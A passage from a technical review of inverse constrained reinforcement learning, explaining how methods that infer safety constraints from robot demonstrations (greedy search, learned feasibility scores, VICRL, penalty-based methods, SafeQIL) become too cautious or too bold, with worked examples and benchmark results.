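Scobee and Sastry first tested their method on a nine-by-nine grid. The simulated expert had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right by a short path, and could move in eight directions. The true constraints included some states, an action and a type of terrain. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm selected only true constraints.

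The algorithm missed one of the true rules, a ban on diagonal moves up and to the left. An expert heading right would hardly ever make such a move even if it were allowed, so its absence gave the algorithm no reason to forbid it. The omission makes no difference on this task, but if the robot later had to travel to the top-left corner, the move would be useful and the robot would treat it as allowed.

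Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten random draws for each setting. They measured the false positive rate, the share of selected constraints that were not real, which they could do only because they knew the true constraints. The rate rose with lower thresholds and fell with more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrations very closely but many of its constraints were false, so a user who judged the model by its fit would have chosen one of the worst settings. Scobee and Sastry settled on a threshold of 0.1 because it gave few false positives with enough demonstrations and still fitted them well.

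This was also a favourable test because the demonstrations came from the same probability model that the algorithm uses, so the expert's imperfection matched the algorithm's assumptions exactly.

In a harder test, Scobee and Sastry had sixteen volunteers walk around an obstacle on the floor and converted the walks into moves on a grid of one-foot squares. The reward, including its scale, came from people's earlier walks without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the floor but didn't mark all of its squares, although the ones it marked made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares of open floor as forbidden. Marking the rest of the obstacle would have required a lower threshold, which could have added more false squares. Changing the single threshold therefore couldn't correct both the missed squares, which made the learner too bold, and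 the false ones, which made it too cautious.

McPherson and colleagues ran into the same difficulty on a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random wrong direction. With 100 simulated demonstrations, the first three constraints raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. Stopping there would have missed the fifth constraint, which was a true one. The sixth was false, and adding it would have forbidden a safe state just outside the area that the demonstrations covered.

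Stocking and colleagues tested the ranking on a simulated pendulum with 100 candidate regions, one of them truly forbidden. The demonstrations came from an ordinary trajectory optimiser instead of the learner's own model, which made the test fairer. On suitable grids, the true region was among the five most likely after nine demonstrations. This narrows the search well, but a robot that forbade all five would also rule out at least four safe regions.

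### When the assumptions fail

These conclusions depend on the learner having the right reward. If its reward leaves out a toll on the spare route, and so values that route at 5 instead of 2, the spare route looks the most suspicious of the three even though it is safe. If the learner instead undervalues the shortcut at 2, the shortcut looks no more suspicious than the spare route.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong reward on their own method, which also compares the expert with better-scoring alternatives. They replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict its values, inferred the constraint, and trained a policy to satisfy it. Violations rose on all five simulated robot tasks. For a four-legged robot with a joint-speed limit, they rose from 15 to 89 steps in every 1,000. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well as its value reduced this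 to 67 and also helped on the other tasks. But the extra training uses the slope of the true reward, which a learner without the reward wouldn't have.

The inference also requires an expert who is good at finding high-reward permitted routes. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a short departure from a demonstration, followed by the best permitted continuation, earns more than the expert did, at least one step of the departure must break the constraint. Otherwise the whole run would be permitted and would beat the expert's, which is impossible if the expert's run is the best permitted one. The proof requires exact knowledge of how the world responds and of the value of each continuation.

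They then checked the claim with learned estimates of both. They altered the expert's actions at random in a learned simulator and kept the runs that appeared to beat the expert. Across the five tasks, between 92% and 100% of these runs contained an unsafe step. This is partly because violations are common in these tasks. For a two-legged walking robot with a speed limit, 97% of the states in the selected runs were unsafe, but so were about 74% of the states in an ordinary collection of imperfect runs. The difference was larger for a four-legged robot with a speed limit, where the figures were 85% and 23%. In both tasks the reward increases with speed, so beating the expert almost requires breaking the limit.

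Human experts fall short of the best route more often. Chou and colleagues allow for this by assuming a maximum shortfall. If a demonstrated path is 11 metres long and the expert's path is never more than 10% longer than the best one, only paths shorter than 10 metres are certain to be unsafe. This avoids marking safe routes as unsafe, but if the allowance is large, the learner finds out very little. For people steering a simulated car around a box, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly unsafe if it scored more than 10% better than the demonstration. For smaller improvements, they reduced the probability that the path was unsafe steadily, down to zero for no improvement. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments.

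An expert may also have skipped a route because they didn't know it existed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when a learner infers rewards but is wrong about which options the person had. In its example, a shopper picks one packet of peanuts, and a robot wrongly assumes that the shopper could also see another. In the worst case, the robot infers the opposite of what the shopper wants. In constraint inference, this mistake can make the learner too cautious. A driver who has never heard of a quick side street produces the same demonstrations as one who knows it is closed, so the learner may treat an open street as forbidden.

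The method works worst when the demonstrations contain a violation. Suppose the expert takes the shortcut once in 100 runs. Any constraint that forbids the shortcut now has a likelihood of zero, whatever happened in the other 99 runs, so the learner must leave it open, and the model still gives it a probability of 0.64. Forbidding the spare route, which is safe, still gains 0.09, so with a threshold of 0.05 the learner forbids that route while leaving the dangerous shortcut open. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that someone must first remove any run that breaks the rules, which takes some knowledge of the rules the learner is meant to find.

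Later methods relax this requirement. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* infers constraints that the expert respects only on average, so a single run that breaks a constraint no longer rules it out. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a probability for each possible set of constraints instead of choosing one, and can learn from imperfect demonstrations and fragments of runs. They report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods.

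## How does a learned safety score make the learner too cautious or too bold?

The greedy search tests one candidate constraint at a time, so someone must first divide the world into a manageable list of candidates. A walking robot has too many possible states for this. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner often used in tests, has a state of 18 numbers, and dividing the range of each into just ten intervals would give 10¹⁸ cells. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that gives a safety score to any step the robot might take. Many later methods build on this score, which can make the learner too cautious or too bold in new ways.

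### From a prohibition to a score

The network takes a state and an action and returns a feasibility score φ between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the step looks allowed. The score of a trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps:

φ(τ) = φ(s₀, a₀) × φ(s₁, a₁) × φ(s₂, a₂) × …

This product takes the place of the yes-or-no constraint in the exponential model, so the probability of a trajectory becomes

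P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) φ(τ) / Z(φ)

where Z(φ) is the sum of exp(β R) φ over all trajectories. A score of 0 removes a trajectory, just as a prohibition would. A score of 1 leaves its weight unchanged, and any score in between shrinks the weight.

As before, the learner adjusts φ to make the demonstrations as likely as possible. The gradient of the log-likelihood per demonstration is

∇L = average of ∇ ln φ(τ) over the demonstrations − average of ∇ ln φ(τ) over the learner's own trajectories

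Training raises the scores of steps the expert takes and lowers the scores of steps the learner takes. When both take a step equally often, the two effects cancel.

Suppose each of the four routes has its own score, which starts at 1, and β = 1. The gradient with respect to ln φ is then −0.64 for the shortcut, −0.09 for the spare route and −0.03 for the slow one. These are the same numbers as when the learner could adjust the reward of each route, because ln φ adds to the exponent as a reward does. But ln φ can't be positive, so a score can make a route less attractive but never more. If the learner keeps following this gradient, every score except that of the expert's route falls to zero, so replacing the prohibition with a score doesn't remove the tendency to forbid every route but the expert's.

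A learned safety score copes better than the greedy search with an expert who lapses. One lapse in 100 runs forced the greedy search to leave the shortcut fully open, but the shortcut's score can keep falling until the model's probability for that route is 0.01, its share of the demonstrations. If the spare and slow routes have already dropped to zero, this happens at φ ≈ 0.004. The learner then takes the shortcut as often as the expert did, which is tolerable for one lapse in 100 runs but not for one in five.

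### Taking turns

Computing the gradient requires trajectories from the learner's own policy, which depends on the scores. Malik and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps. In the policy step, they train the robot to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected cost, 1 − φ(τ), within a budget. In the constraint step, they run the new policy, compare its trajectories with the demonstrations and adjust the scores.

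On the four routes, this would ideally take two rounds. In the first, the robot takes the shortcut, which no demonstration contains, so the shortcut's score falls. In the second, it takes the expert's route, its runs match the demonstrations, and learning stops. The spare and slow routes keep their initial scores because the robot never tried them.

This good outcome depends on the policy always taking the best route that the learned scores leave open. The exponential model assumes a more random policy, which also takes the spare and slow routes and so drives their scores down. An entropy bonus in the policy step is meant to produce this randomness, but Malik and colleagues set it to zero in all their experiments. The policy then gains little by visiting low-reward safe steps, so their scores depend mostly on how the network generalises. A network that has learned to give low scores along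 the shortcut may also give low scores to a safe route that looks similar.

Training a new policy after every change to the scores would be slow, so Malik and colleagues reuse trajectories from an older policy and weight each step by its new score divided by its old one. If a step's score has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, the step counts half as much. These weights become unreliable when the two policies differ too much, so the method stops updating the scores once the estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies passes a limit. Removing either the reweighting or the limit made the results worse on HalfCheetah.

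### The settings that fix the balance

Malik and colleagues control the learner's caution through a penalty on the size of the constraint, a cost budget and a Lagrange multiplier.

The size penalty subtracts δ × (1 − φ(τ)) for each trajectory, both in the demonstrations and in the learner's runs. This favours scores close to 1, to explain the expert's behaviour with as few constraints as possible. The weight δ must be less than 1 and was set to 0.5 or 0.6.

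A short calculation suggests that the penalty slows the slide towards forbidding everything but doesn't stop it. For a route that appears only in the learner's runs, with probability p, the likelihood pushes ln φ down at a rate of p and the penalty pushes it up at a rate of δ × φ × p, if both terms are averages over the same fixed runs. Since δ is less than 1 and φ is at most 1, the downward push is always larger. With δ = 0.5, the initial push on the shortcut drops from −0.64 to −0.32, and the push on the two safe routes also halves. The penalty can do more in a network, where raising the scores of some steps also raises those of similar ones.

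A network of this kind never returns a score of exactly 1, so every policy has some estimated cost and none could meet a cost budget d of exactly zero. Malik and colleagues say they therefore use a very small budget, though they list it as 0.0 in their settings.

The Lagrange multiplier λ converts cost into lost reward. The policy maximises

expected reward + entropy / β − λ × (expected cost − d)

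while λ rises whenever the cost is over budget and falls, though never below zero, whenever it is under. If the budget really is zero, λ can never fall, because the estimated cost is always positive. The robot then becomes more and more cautious the longer it trains, and the number of training steps becomes another setting for the balance.

### Simulated robots, and a test that exposed excess caution

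Malik and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. One trained an ordinary classifier to tell expert trajectories from the learner's and used its output as the score. The other adapted generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a discriminator and a policy train against each other. In the adapted version, the robot's reward at each step is r + ln φ, so the constraint acts as a penalty.

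The main tests used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, whose state has 113 numbers. Both earned reward for distance covered in any direction, and both move backwards more easily than forwards. The hidden constraint forbade going more than 3 units backwards from the origin. With 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant, the full method and the GAIL version both reached the expert's level, while the classifier did much worse. In a smaller test, a robot was meant to go clockwise round a track, collecting 3 points at certain tiles, but it could earn more by moving back and forth over one tile. The full method and the GAIL version both learned to avoid this from a single demonstration.

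Up to this point in the study, the penalty in the reward looked just as good as the full method. Malik and colleagues then transferred the constraints learned on Ant to two other robots, an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple point that earned reward for moving in a wide circle. With the constraint from the full method, both robots performed at the expert's level. With the constraints from the other two methods, the robots never broke the rule, but they earned less than a robot trained with no constraint, even though the simulator ended that robot's runs as soon as it broke the rule. Malik and colleagues conclude that these two methods had forbidden far too many steps.

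This clearly shows the conservative error. The error could not be seen on the original robot, because the expert's behaviour was still allowed and that robot needed nothing else. A researcher who counted only violations would have given all three methods a perfect score.

### A distribution of scores

The network may return 0.5 because the evidence about a step is evenly split or because there is no evidence, and a single score can't distinguish the two cases. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) proposed Variational Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (VICRL), which learns a probability distribution over φ for each step.

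The distribution is a Beta distribution, a standard choice for numbers between 0 and 1. It has two positive parameters, a and b, which the network returns for each state and action. Its mean is a/(a + b). With a = b = 1, every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With a = b = 50, the mean is still 0.5, but the score is almost certainly between 0.4 and 0.6.

The learner begins with a prior, the distribution it assumes before it has seen any data, and maximises

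average of ln P(demonstrations | φ) − D(learned distribution ‖ prior)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the average runs over scores drawn from the learned distribution. The divergence replaces the size penalty. Suppose the prior is a = 9, b = 1, which expects most steps to be allowed. Moving a step to a = b = 1, or complete ignorance, costs 5.8 nats, and moving it to a = 1, b = 9, or probably forbidden, costs 21.7. The demonstrations have to improve the fit by more than that before the learner forbids the step. A less trusting prior would make forbidding cheaper, so the prior now does part of the work of setting the balance, and the user still has to choose it.

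Liu and colleagues say their robot must satisfy all the constraints it samples from this distribution, which makes its policy more conservative where the scores are uncertain. Later methods let the user state the desired confidence directly.

### What the benchmark found

Liu and colleagues tested VICRL against the methods from the earlier study on five simulated robots and a highway-driving task. They generated the demonstrations using policies trained with the true constraint. Each table entry gives the average reward earned before the first violation, followed by the share of runs that broke the constraint.

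| Task | Classifier | Penalty in the reward | Single score | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 870; 47% | 3,480; 0% | 3,020; 40% | 3,810; 0% |
| Ant | 12,000; 0% | 7,210; 0% | 8,550; 0% | 13,700; 2% |
| Pendulum | 5.73; 58% | 0.85; 100% | 1.02; 73% | 6.64; 39% |
| Walker | 48.7; 0% | 28.4; 0% | 127; 19% | 93.4; 7% |
| Swimmer | 141; 84% | 578; 42% | 63.7; 88% | 191; 59% |
| Highway, speed limit | −0.29; 33% | −19.3; 14% | 0.97; 31% | −0.90; 24% |
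| Highway, following distance | 3.84; 33% | −17.0; 19% | 2.15; 41% | 4.60; 31% |

VICRL performed best overall, but no method was best on every task, and results varied widely between training runs. On Walker, a two-legged robot, VICRL's average of 93.4 had a standard deviation of 94.

The penalty in the reward made the learner too cautious on Ant, where it never broke the constraint but earned about half as much as VICRL. It made the learner too bold on the pendulum task, where the robot balances a pole on a cart, and the constraint was broken in every run. That task deliberately places the highest reward close to the forbidden zone. The reward rises from 0.1 to 1 per step as the cart moves left, reaching its maximum at −0.01, and the forbidden zone starts at −0.015. The best safe policy balances the pole in the narrow strip between these two positions. Even VICRL broke the constraint in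 39% of runs.

For the highway task, Liu and colleagues built 3,041 scenarios from recordings of German motorways, with a speed limit of 40 metres per second or a minimum gap of 20 metres. The method that put a penalty in the reward had the fewest violations here, but its car left the road much more often than with the other methods. None of the methods reliably prevented collisions. These are poor results for a safety method, and the constraint in these tests was a threshold on a single quantity.

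Liu and colleagues tested the effect of imperfect experts by including trajectories with violations, which made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the set. The learner committed more violations and earned less reward, especially with the classifier and the penalty in the reward. The single-score method deteriorated least, but its results were still much worse at 80%. They also added random noise to the robots' movements. The methods tolerated noise until its standard deviation reached about 0.1, and a moderate amount reduced violations for the classifier and the single score because it led them to learn stricter constraints.

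The most direct evidence of excess caution comes from four small grids, where Liu and colleagues could draw the learned constraint next to the true one. The learned constraint was usually larger, even when the learned policy closely matched the expert's. The single-score method and VICRL both include a size penalty to discourage large constraints, but its effect was limited, as expected from the calculation for that penalty.

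### Two hundred nearly perfect steps

Some of this caution may come from multiplying the scores. Suppose the expert's route takes 200 steps and the network gives each step a score of 0.99. The trajectory's score is then 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 and its cost is 0.87, so it counts as a likely violation even though no single step looks unsafe. In the exponential model, its weight drops from 20.1 to 2.7, the same as the slow route's.

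Multiplying the step scores treats the doubts about the steps as independent. If each of the 200 steps carried a separate 1% risk, the chance of a safe run would be 0.13. But neighbouring steps pass through almost the same states, so the doubt about them is usually shared. If a single uncertainty lies behind all 200 scores, the chance that the whole run is safe is 0.99.

The penalty also grows with the number of steps, whatever the robot is doing. Demonstrations on HalfCheetah last 1,000 steps. To keep the total penalty for such a run below 0.1, the average score per step has to be about 0.9999, and a network trained on ten demonstrations is unlikely to be that precise.

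Papadopoulos and Vouros criticise the product for a related reason. If one step falls outside the demonstrations and scores close to zero, the cost of the whole trajectory is close to 1, whatever happens afterwards. A robot that strays briefly gets no credit for returning to demonstrated behaviour, so it has no reason to learn how to recover.

Adding the costs of the steps instead of multiplying their scores still penalises long routes. Without discounting, 200 steps at 0.99 have a total cost of 2, while a short route with one step at 0.5 and the rest at 1 has a cost of only 0.5. In their 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues mention that a network could also give a whole trajectory a single cost that doesn't split into steps. This could avoid falsely treating the steps as independent, but it would give the robot less guidance about which step to change.

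### One doubtful step on a profitable route

One uncertain step is enough to cause the opposite error. Suppose the network gives one step of the shortcut a safety score of 0.5, indicating uncertainty about whether it is safe, and gives every other step on the four routes a score of 1. The shortcut's weight falls by half, from 54.6 to 27.3, but the expert's route has a weight of only 20.1. The shortcut is still the most likely route under the model, with a probability of 0.47, compared with 0.35 for the expert's route.

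To put the expert's route ahead, the shortcut's score has to fall below

exp(−β × (4 − 3)) = 0.37

When β = 1, a score of 0.5 has the same effect as subtracting ln 2 ≈ 0.69 from the reward. The shortcut's advantage is 1, so this penalty is too small to cancel it. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe this danger, where a trajectory with scores around 0.5 looks promising because its reward is high.

The threshold depends on the scale of the reward. At β = 1, the shortcut's score has to fall below 0.37 before the robot prefers the expert's route. Doubling β to 2 lowers the threshold to 0.14, and measuring the reward in feet instead of metres lowers it from 0.37 to 0.04. The choice of units therefore affects how low a step's safety score must be before the robot prefers another route. Scores also multiply across steps, so two steps at 0.5 give 0.25, which is below the threshold at β = 1, while a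 single step at 0.5 is not. A brief danger therefore counts for less than a long one, even if it is just as deadly.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, describe a problem they call constraint forgetting. Once the robot has learned to avoid a dangerous area, its new trajectories no longer enter it, so the network gets no further data about that area and its scores there can drift back up. Updates also conflict once the robot behaves like the expert, because the same steps then appear as good examples in the demonstrations and as bad ones in the learner's runs. Scores near 0.5 are therefore common for reasons unrelated to risk.

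Peng and Billard keep the most suspicious states from earlier rounds in a memory and train on them again. They also discard any learner trajectory whose reward doesn't exceed the demonstration's by a chosen margin. In the four-route example, only the shortcut would pass this filter, so the network would never treat the spare and slow routes as bad examples.

Their other change is to the cut-off between safe and unsafe. A network trained to recognise demonstrated states estimates the chance that a state is labelled as a demonstration, and many safe states have no label. Let f be the share of safe states that do. If safe states are equally likely to be labelled wherever they are, then

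chance of a label = f × chance of being safe

so a state is more likely safe than not when its score is above 0.5 × f, instead of 0.5. If the demonstrations cover one third of the safe states, the cut-off is 0.17. On three simulated tasks, their full method recovered the constraints more accurately and led to safer policies than the single-score method. But in these experiments they treated f as a setting to tune, and it expresses a belief about how much of the undemonstrated world is dangerous. The assumption behind the formula is also doubtful for a good expert, who chooses safe routes by their reward and not at random.

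### How far a budget helps

The cost budget should, in principle, keep the robot from choosing the shortcut for its high reward. Malik and colleagues argue that the budget works as a cut-off, so a trajectory whose cost is within the budget keeps its full weight and any other trajectory gets a weight of zero. With a safety score of 0.5, the shortcut has a cost of 0.5, so under a budget of 0.1 the robot would never take it, however high the reward.

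The proof reaches this result by choosing a separate multiplier for each trajectory, but the algorithm has only one multiplier, and its budget applies to the average cost. Doubt about a step lowers its learned cost, so a reward-maximising robot takes it more often. With a budget of 0.1, the robot can take the shortcut one time in five, for an average cost of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. That is twice as often as when the shortcut's full cost is known.

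A budget reduces the influence of the reward's scale if training runs for long enough. When the shortcut's cost is 0.5, the multiplier has to exceed 2 to make the shortcut less attractive than the expert's route. Suppose the multiplier starts at 1 and each update adds 0.1 times the excess cost. With a budget of zero and a robot that always takes the shortcut, the multiplier reaches 2 after 20 updates. If all the rewards were ten times larger, it would have to reach 20, which takes 380 updates. If training stops after 100 updates, the robot is safe with the original rewards but still takes the shortcut every time with the larger ones.

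The budget can't correct the scores, and it can favour an unsafe shortcut over a safe route that is long. Suppose the expert's route has 200 steps, each scored 0.99, and the shortcut has 50, with 49 scored 0.99 and one scored 0.5. The shortcut's cost is 0.69, compared with 0.87 for the expert's route. If these are the only routes, no policy meets a budget of 0.1, so the multiplier keeps growing until cost outweighs everything else. The robot then takes the shortcut because it appears less dangerous. Here a tighter budget makes the robot bolder, the opposite of what the user intended.

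### Would a penalty in the reward do as well?

These methods are hard to tune because the network, the multiplier and the policy all have to adapt to one another during training. In 2024, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argued in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the multiplier λ is unnecessary. The robot maximises r − λc. If multiplying an allowed cost function c by a positive number always gives another allowed cost function, the learner can learn the product λc directly. They proved that, under this condition, the problems with and without a separate multiplier have the same solution. The task is then ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with a learned penalty subtracted from the known reward.

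The condition rules out a score between 0 and 1, since the cost 1 − φ can never exceed 1. Hugessen and colleagues instead used a network whose output has no upper limit. To keep it stable, they penalised the square of the learned cost, but only on the expert's trajectories, where the true cost should be zero. This penalty does not discourage a large cost elsewhere, so it protects less against excess caution than the size penalty was meant to.

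In tests on the benchmark's five simulated robots, even the basic version of the idea broke the constraint less often than the single-score method on most summary measures. An improved version also earned significantly more reward. When some of the demonstrations contained violations, the improved version again did at least as well as the single-score method, and both had violation rates near zero.

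These results show that a well-built penalty can compete with a separate constraint, and that the penalty was weak in the earlier tests partly because of how it was implemented. They don't show that the penalty itself is better, because Hugessen and colleagues also used a different algorithm to train the policy. They couldn't get that algorithm to work well with the single-score method. They acknowledge the difference in algorithms and the high variation between runs, and they left VICRL out of the comparison.

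The main objection is about what happens when the task changes. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mathematically compares learning a penalty with learning a separate constraint. The penalty needs fewer samples. The upper bound on the number of samples is larger for the constraint by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 10,000 for 0.99. The extra samples are used to work out which actions would have earned more reward than the expert's.

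In return, a hard constraint still holds when the reward or the robot's surroundings change, as long as the same steps remain dangerous. A penalty may fail after such a change, as in the earlier example where roadworks made the penalised shortcut the best route. Yue and colleagues prove the general conditions under which this happens. They also tested it on four grids, where the target task had more random movement than the source task and a goal reward 2 to 15 times as large. The penalties led to unsafe policies in the target tasks, while the learned constraints kept the cost at zero and the reward close to the expert's. The test was severe, but a household robot could easily meet a task worth several times more than the one it learned from.

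Hugessen and colleagues had already proposed a way round this: the learned penalty can serve as a cost function in the new task, enforced by a new multiplier, so that its weight against the reward is no longer fixed. Yue and colleagues tested it as a penalty rather than as a cost function, so their experiment doesn't refute this proposal. But the proposal brings back the problem of the budget. A budget of zero forbids every step with even a slight learned penalty, including safe steps that the network penalised by mistake. Yue and colleagues note that with a budget above zero their safety guarantee no longer holds, even for a separately learned cost. That includes the neural methods here, whose scores never quite reach 1.

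A separate constraint doesn't transfer perfectly to systems with different dynamics either. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint-learning methods learn to avoid states in which failure has become inevitable, as well as failure itself. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. A safe driver never gets closer than that to a wall at that speed, so the learner forbids it. The learned constraint is then too bold for a car with half the braking power, which needs 50 metres, and too cautious for one with better brakes.

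## Can the balance be set step by step instead of trajectory by trajectory?

Papadopoulos and Vouros's method, SafeQIL, judges each state the robot passes through instead of giving the whole trajectory a single score. The robot receives the full task reward in familiar states, but only part of it, plus a penalty, in unfamiliar ones. The full reward resumes once the robot returns to a familiar state, so one bad step no longer gives the whole trajectory a bad score.

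SafeQIL trains a policy directly while the robot practises the task, without producing a set of constraints. The hidden rules affect the policy only through the demonstrations.

### The reward for one step

SafeQIL gives each step the reward

R(s, a) = φ(s) r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) ln φ(s)

where r is the task reward and φ(s) is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that the state belongs to the demonstrations. This φ depends on the state alone, whereas the feasibility score in earlier methods also depended on the action. The penalty, ln φ, is zero when φ = 1 and falls without limit as φ approaches zero.

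If a step has a task reward of 2 and φ = 0.5, the robot gets half the reward and half of a −0.69 penalty, for a total of 0.65. At φ = 0.05, the same step gives 0.10 from the reward and −2.85 from the penalty, for a total of −2.75. The total is zero near φ = 0.35. With a task reward of 4, it is zero near φ = 0.25, and with a reward of 100 it is still positive at φ = 0.05, so a large enough reward can outweigh strong doubt.

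Scoring each step separately helps distinguish a robot that strays briefly from one that keeps straying. Suppose a run has ten steps worth 2 each, with no discounting, and the first step is in a state with φ = 0.05. If the robot returns at once to states with φ = 1, its total is −2.75 + 9 × 2 = 15.25. If it stays in states like the first, its total is −27.5. A product of scores would barely distinguish the two runs, giving them costs of 0.95 and almost exactly 1.

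SQIL, one of the older imitation methods that fit Q values, had a simpler pull of this kind. According to the documentation of the "imitation" software library, SQIL gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every step from the robot's own runs a reward of 0. Half of each training batch comes from each source. This draws the robot towards demonstrated states but doesn't account for how well the robot does the task. SafeQIL keeps the equal split and adds the task reward.

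Mixing the two rewards makes sense only if being in an unfamiliar state is never better than doing the task. Papadopoulos and Vouros therefore assume that task rewards are at least zero and penalties at most zero. They say this loses no generality, but the assumption matters more than that suggests. If the task reward is −1 per step, a fully familiar state gets −1, while a state with φ = 0.6 gets −0.6 − 0.20 = −0.80, so the robot does better by straying. Adding a constant to every task reward would remove the negative values, but it would also shift the break-even points. For example, adding 2 to every task reward raises a reward of 2 to 4 and moves its break-even point from 0.35 to 0.25.

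### From likelihood to Q values

The objective starts from the soft-optimal policy of maximum causal entropy, under which the logarithm of an action's probability is Q(s, a) − V(s). Adding this up over the demonstrated steps gives the log-likelihood of the expert's actions:

L = Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

Papadopoulos and Vouros write the policy as proportional to exp(Q) and maximise the sum of Q over the demonstrated steps. This leaves out V, which changes whenever the learner changes a Q value.

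An example with a single state shows why V is needed. Suppose the demonstrated action has a Q value of 3 and the only alternative has 4. Then V = ln(e³ + e⁴) = 4.31, the log-likelihood is −1.31 and the demonstrated action has a probability of 0.27. Adding 10 to both Q values raises the sum that SafeQIL maximises by 10, but the probability stays at 0.27. With V in the formula, the learner can improve the log-likelihood only by raising the demonstrated action's Q value relative to the alternative's.

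SafeQIL uses a cap instead. In any state outside the demonstrations, no action should have a Q value above the lowest Q value of a demonstrated step. The cap partly substitutes for the missing V by holding down the Q values of alternative actions, though Papadopoulos and Vouros require it to hold only in expectation and accept that some undemonstrated steps will exceed it.

The substitution isn't exact, because V compares actions within one state and the cap applies to other states. When the robot is in a demonstrated state, the cap limits an undemonstrated action only through the state it leads to. Suppose γ = 0.9, and the demonstrated action earns 2 and leads to a state worth 10, so its Q value is 11. A shortcut earns 4 and leads to an unfamiliar state. Even if the cap holds that state's value to 10, the shortcut can have a Q value of 13, and the policy then takes it with probability 0.88.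 The shortcut becomes less attractive than the demonstrated action only if penalties farther along bring the unfamiliar state's value below about 7.8.

Papadopoulos and Vouros's earlier method, SCOPIL (*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, 2025), kept the likelihood itself. It maximises task reward and entropy while limiting how far the policy may diverge from the expert in demonstrated states. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, this divergence is the average negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, −ln π(a | s). A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint that the divergence, minus an allowance for entropy, is at most δ. Without the allowance, δ = 0.1 would require the demonstrated actions to have a geometric mean probability of at least about 0.90.

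SCOPIL thus gives the user one number for setting the balance. Its weakness is that δ covers only the states in the demonstrations. In other states, the robot relies on the task reward, the entropy bonus and whatever the policy network has generalised from the demonstrations. SafeQIL addresses those states directly.

### Does the cap follow from the rewards?

Papadopoulos and Vouros support the cap with a theorem for a simplified case in which every state is judged either safe or unsafe, with no probabilities in between, and unsafe states never earn a positive reward. According to the theorem, the Q value of an undemonstrated step under any policy is at most the minimum Q value of the demonstrated steps from the closest demonstrated states the robot can reach later.

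Without that qualification, the theorem is false. Suppose a demonstration has ten steps, each worth 1, and γ = 0.9. The first step has a Q value of 6.51 and the last has a Q value of 1. An undemonstrated state with a penalty of −1, one move away from the start of the demonstration, has a Q value of −1 + 0.9 × 6.51 = 4.86, far above the demonstration's minimum of 1.

The proof is correct that the penalty at the first step is no higher than any demonstrated task reward. But it then assumes that everything afterwards is worth no more than the least valuable demonstrated step, although the robot may rejoin the demonstration at its most valuable point.

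The claim does hold on a narrower reading that compares the robot's value with the value of the demonstrated step where it rejoins. Penalties can't add value before then, and discounting can only shrink what comes later, so 4.86 is below 6.51 as required. If the robot rejoins at a random step, the bound is the average value of the possible rejoining steps, which can be higher than the minimum. A robot that never rejoins collects only penalties, so its value is at most zero.

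Even this version requires that no policy can beat the expert from the point of return. Papadopoulos and Vouros infer this from the fact that the expert crosses only safe states, but a finite penalty doesn't guarantee it. Suppose an expert in a demonstrated state can expect a total of 2. From that state, the robot makes a move worth 0, enters an undemonstrated state with a penalty of −1, and then reaches a different demonstrated state worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total is 0 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 7.2. The cap should discourage this sort of brief, dangerous shortcut between two safe places, but the theorem's conclusion depends on assuming that no such shortcut gives a higher total than the expert's.

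The bound also no longer holds when the safety judgement is a probability, as it is in the actual algorithm. If the undemonstrated state next to the start of the ten-step demonstration has φ = 0.5 and a task reward of 10, its mixed reward is 4.65 and its Q value is 4.65 + 5.86 = 10.5, well above 6.51. Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that a probabilistic judgement doesn't guarantee the bound, so they impose it during training.

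### Four losses

SafeQIL is a modified version of soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. The actor is the policy, and the critics are two networks that estimate Q values. The algorithm uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overvaluing actions. Slowly changing copies of the critics provide the training targets. The actor learns to choose actions with high Q values.

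After each step in the environment, SafeQIL draws 256 steps from the robot's own runs and 256 from the demonstrations. It updates the discriminator and then the critics, using four squared errors:

- The task loss pulls Q(s, a) towards the task reward plus the discounted value of the next state, as in ordinary soft actor-critic. Its weight is φ(s).
- The safety loss pulls Q(s, a) towards ln φ(s) plus the discounted Q value of the next step. Its weight is 1 − φ(s).
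- The cap loss is (Q(s, a) − c)² when Q exceeds a bound c, and zero otherwise. Its weight is also 1 − φ(s).
- The demonstration loss pulls the Q value of each demonstrated step towards its task reward plus the discounted Q value of the next demonstrated step. It always has full weight.

The first two losses together produce the mixed reward. A weighted sum of two squared errors is smallest at the weighted average of the two targets, which here is φr + (1 − φ) ln φ plus the discounted future, apart from the entropy bonus. Call this average M. When M is above c, adding the cap loss moves the best Q value for that step to

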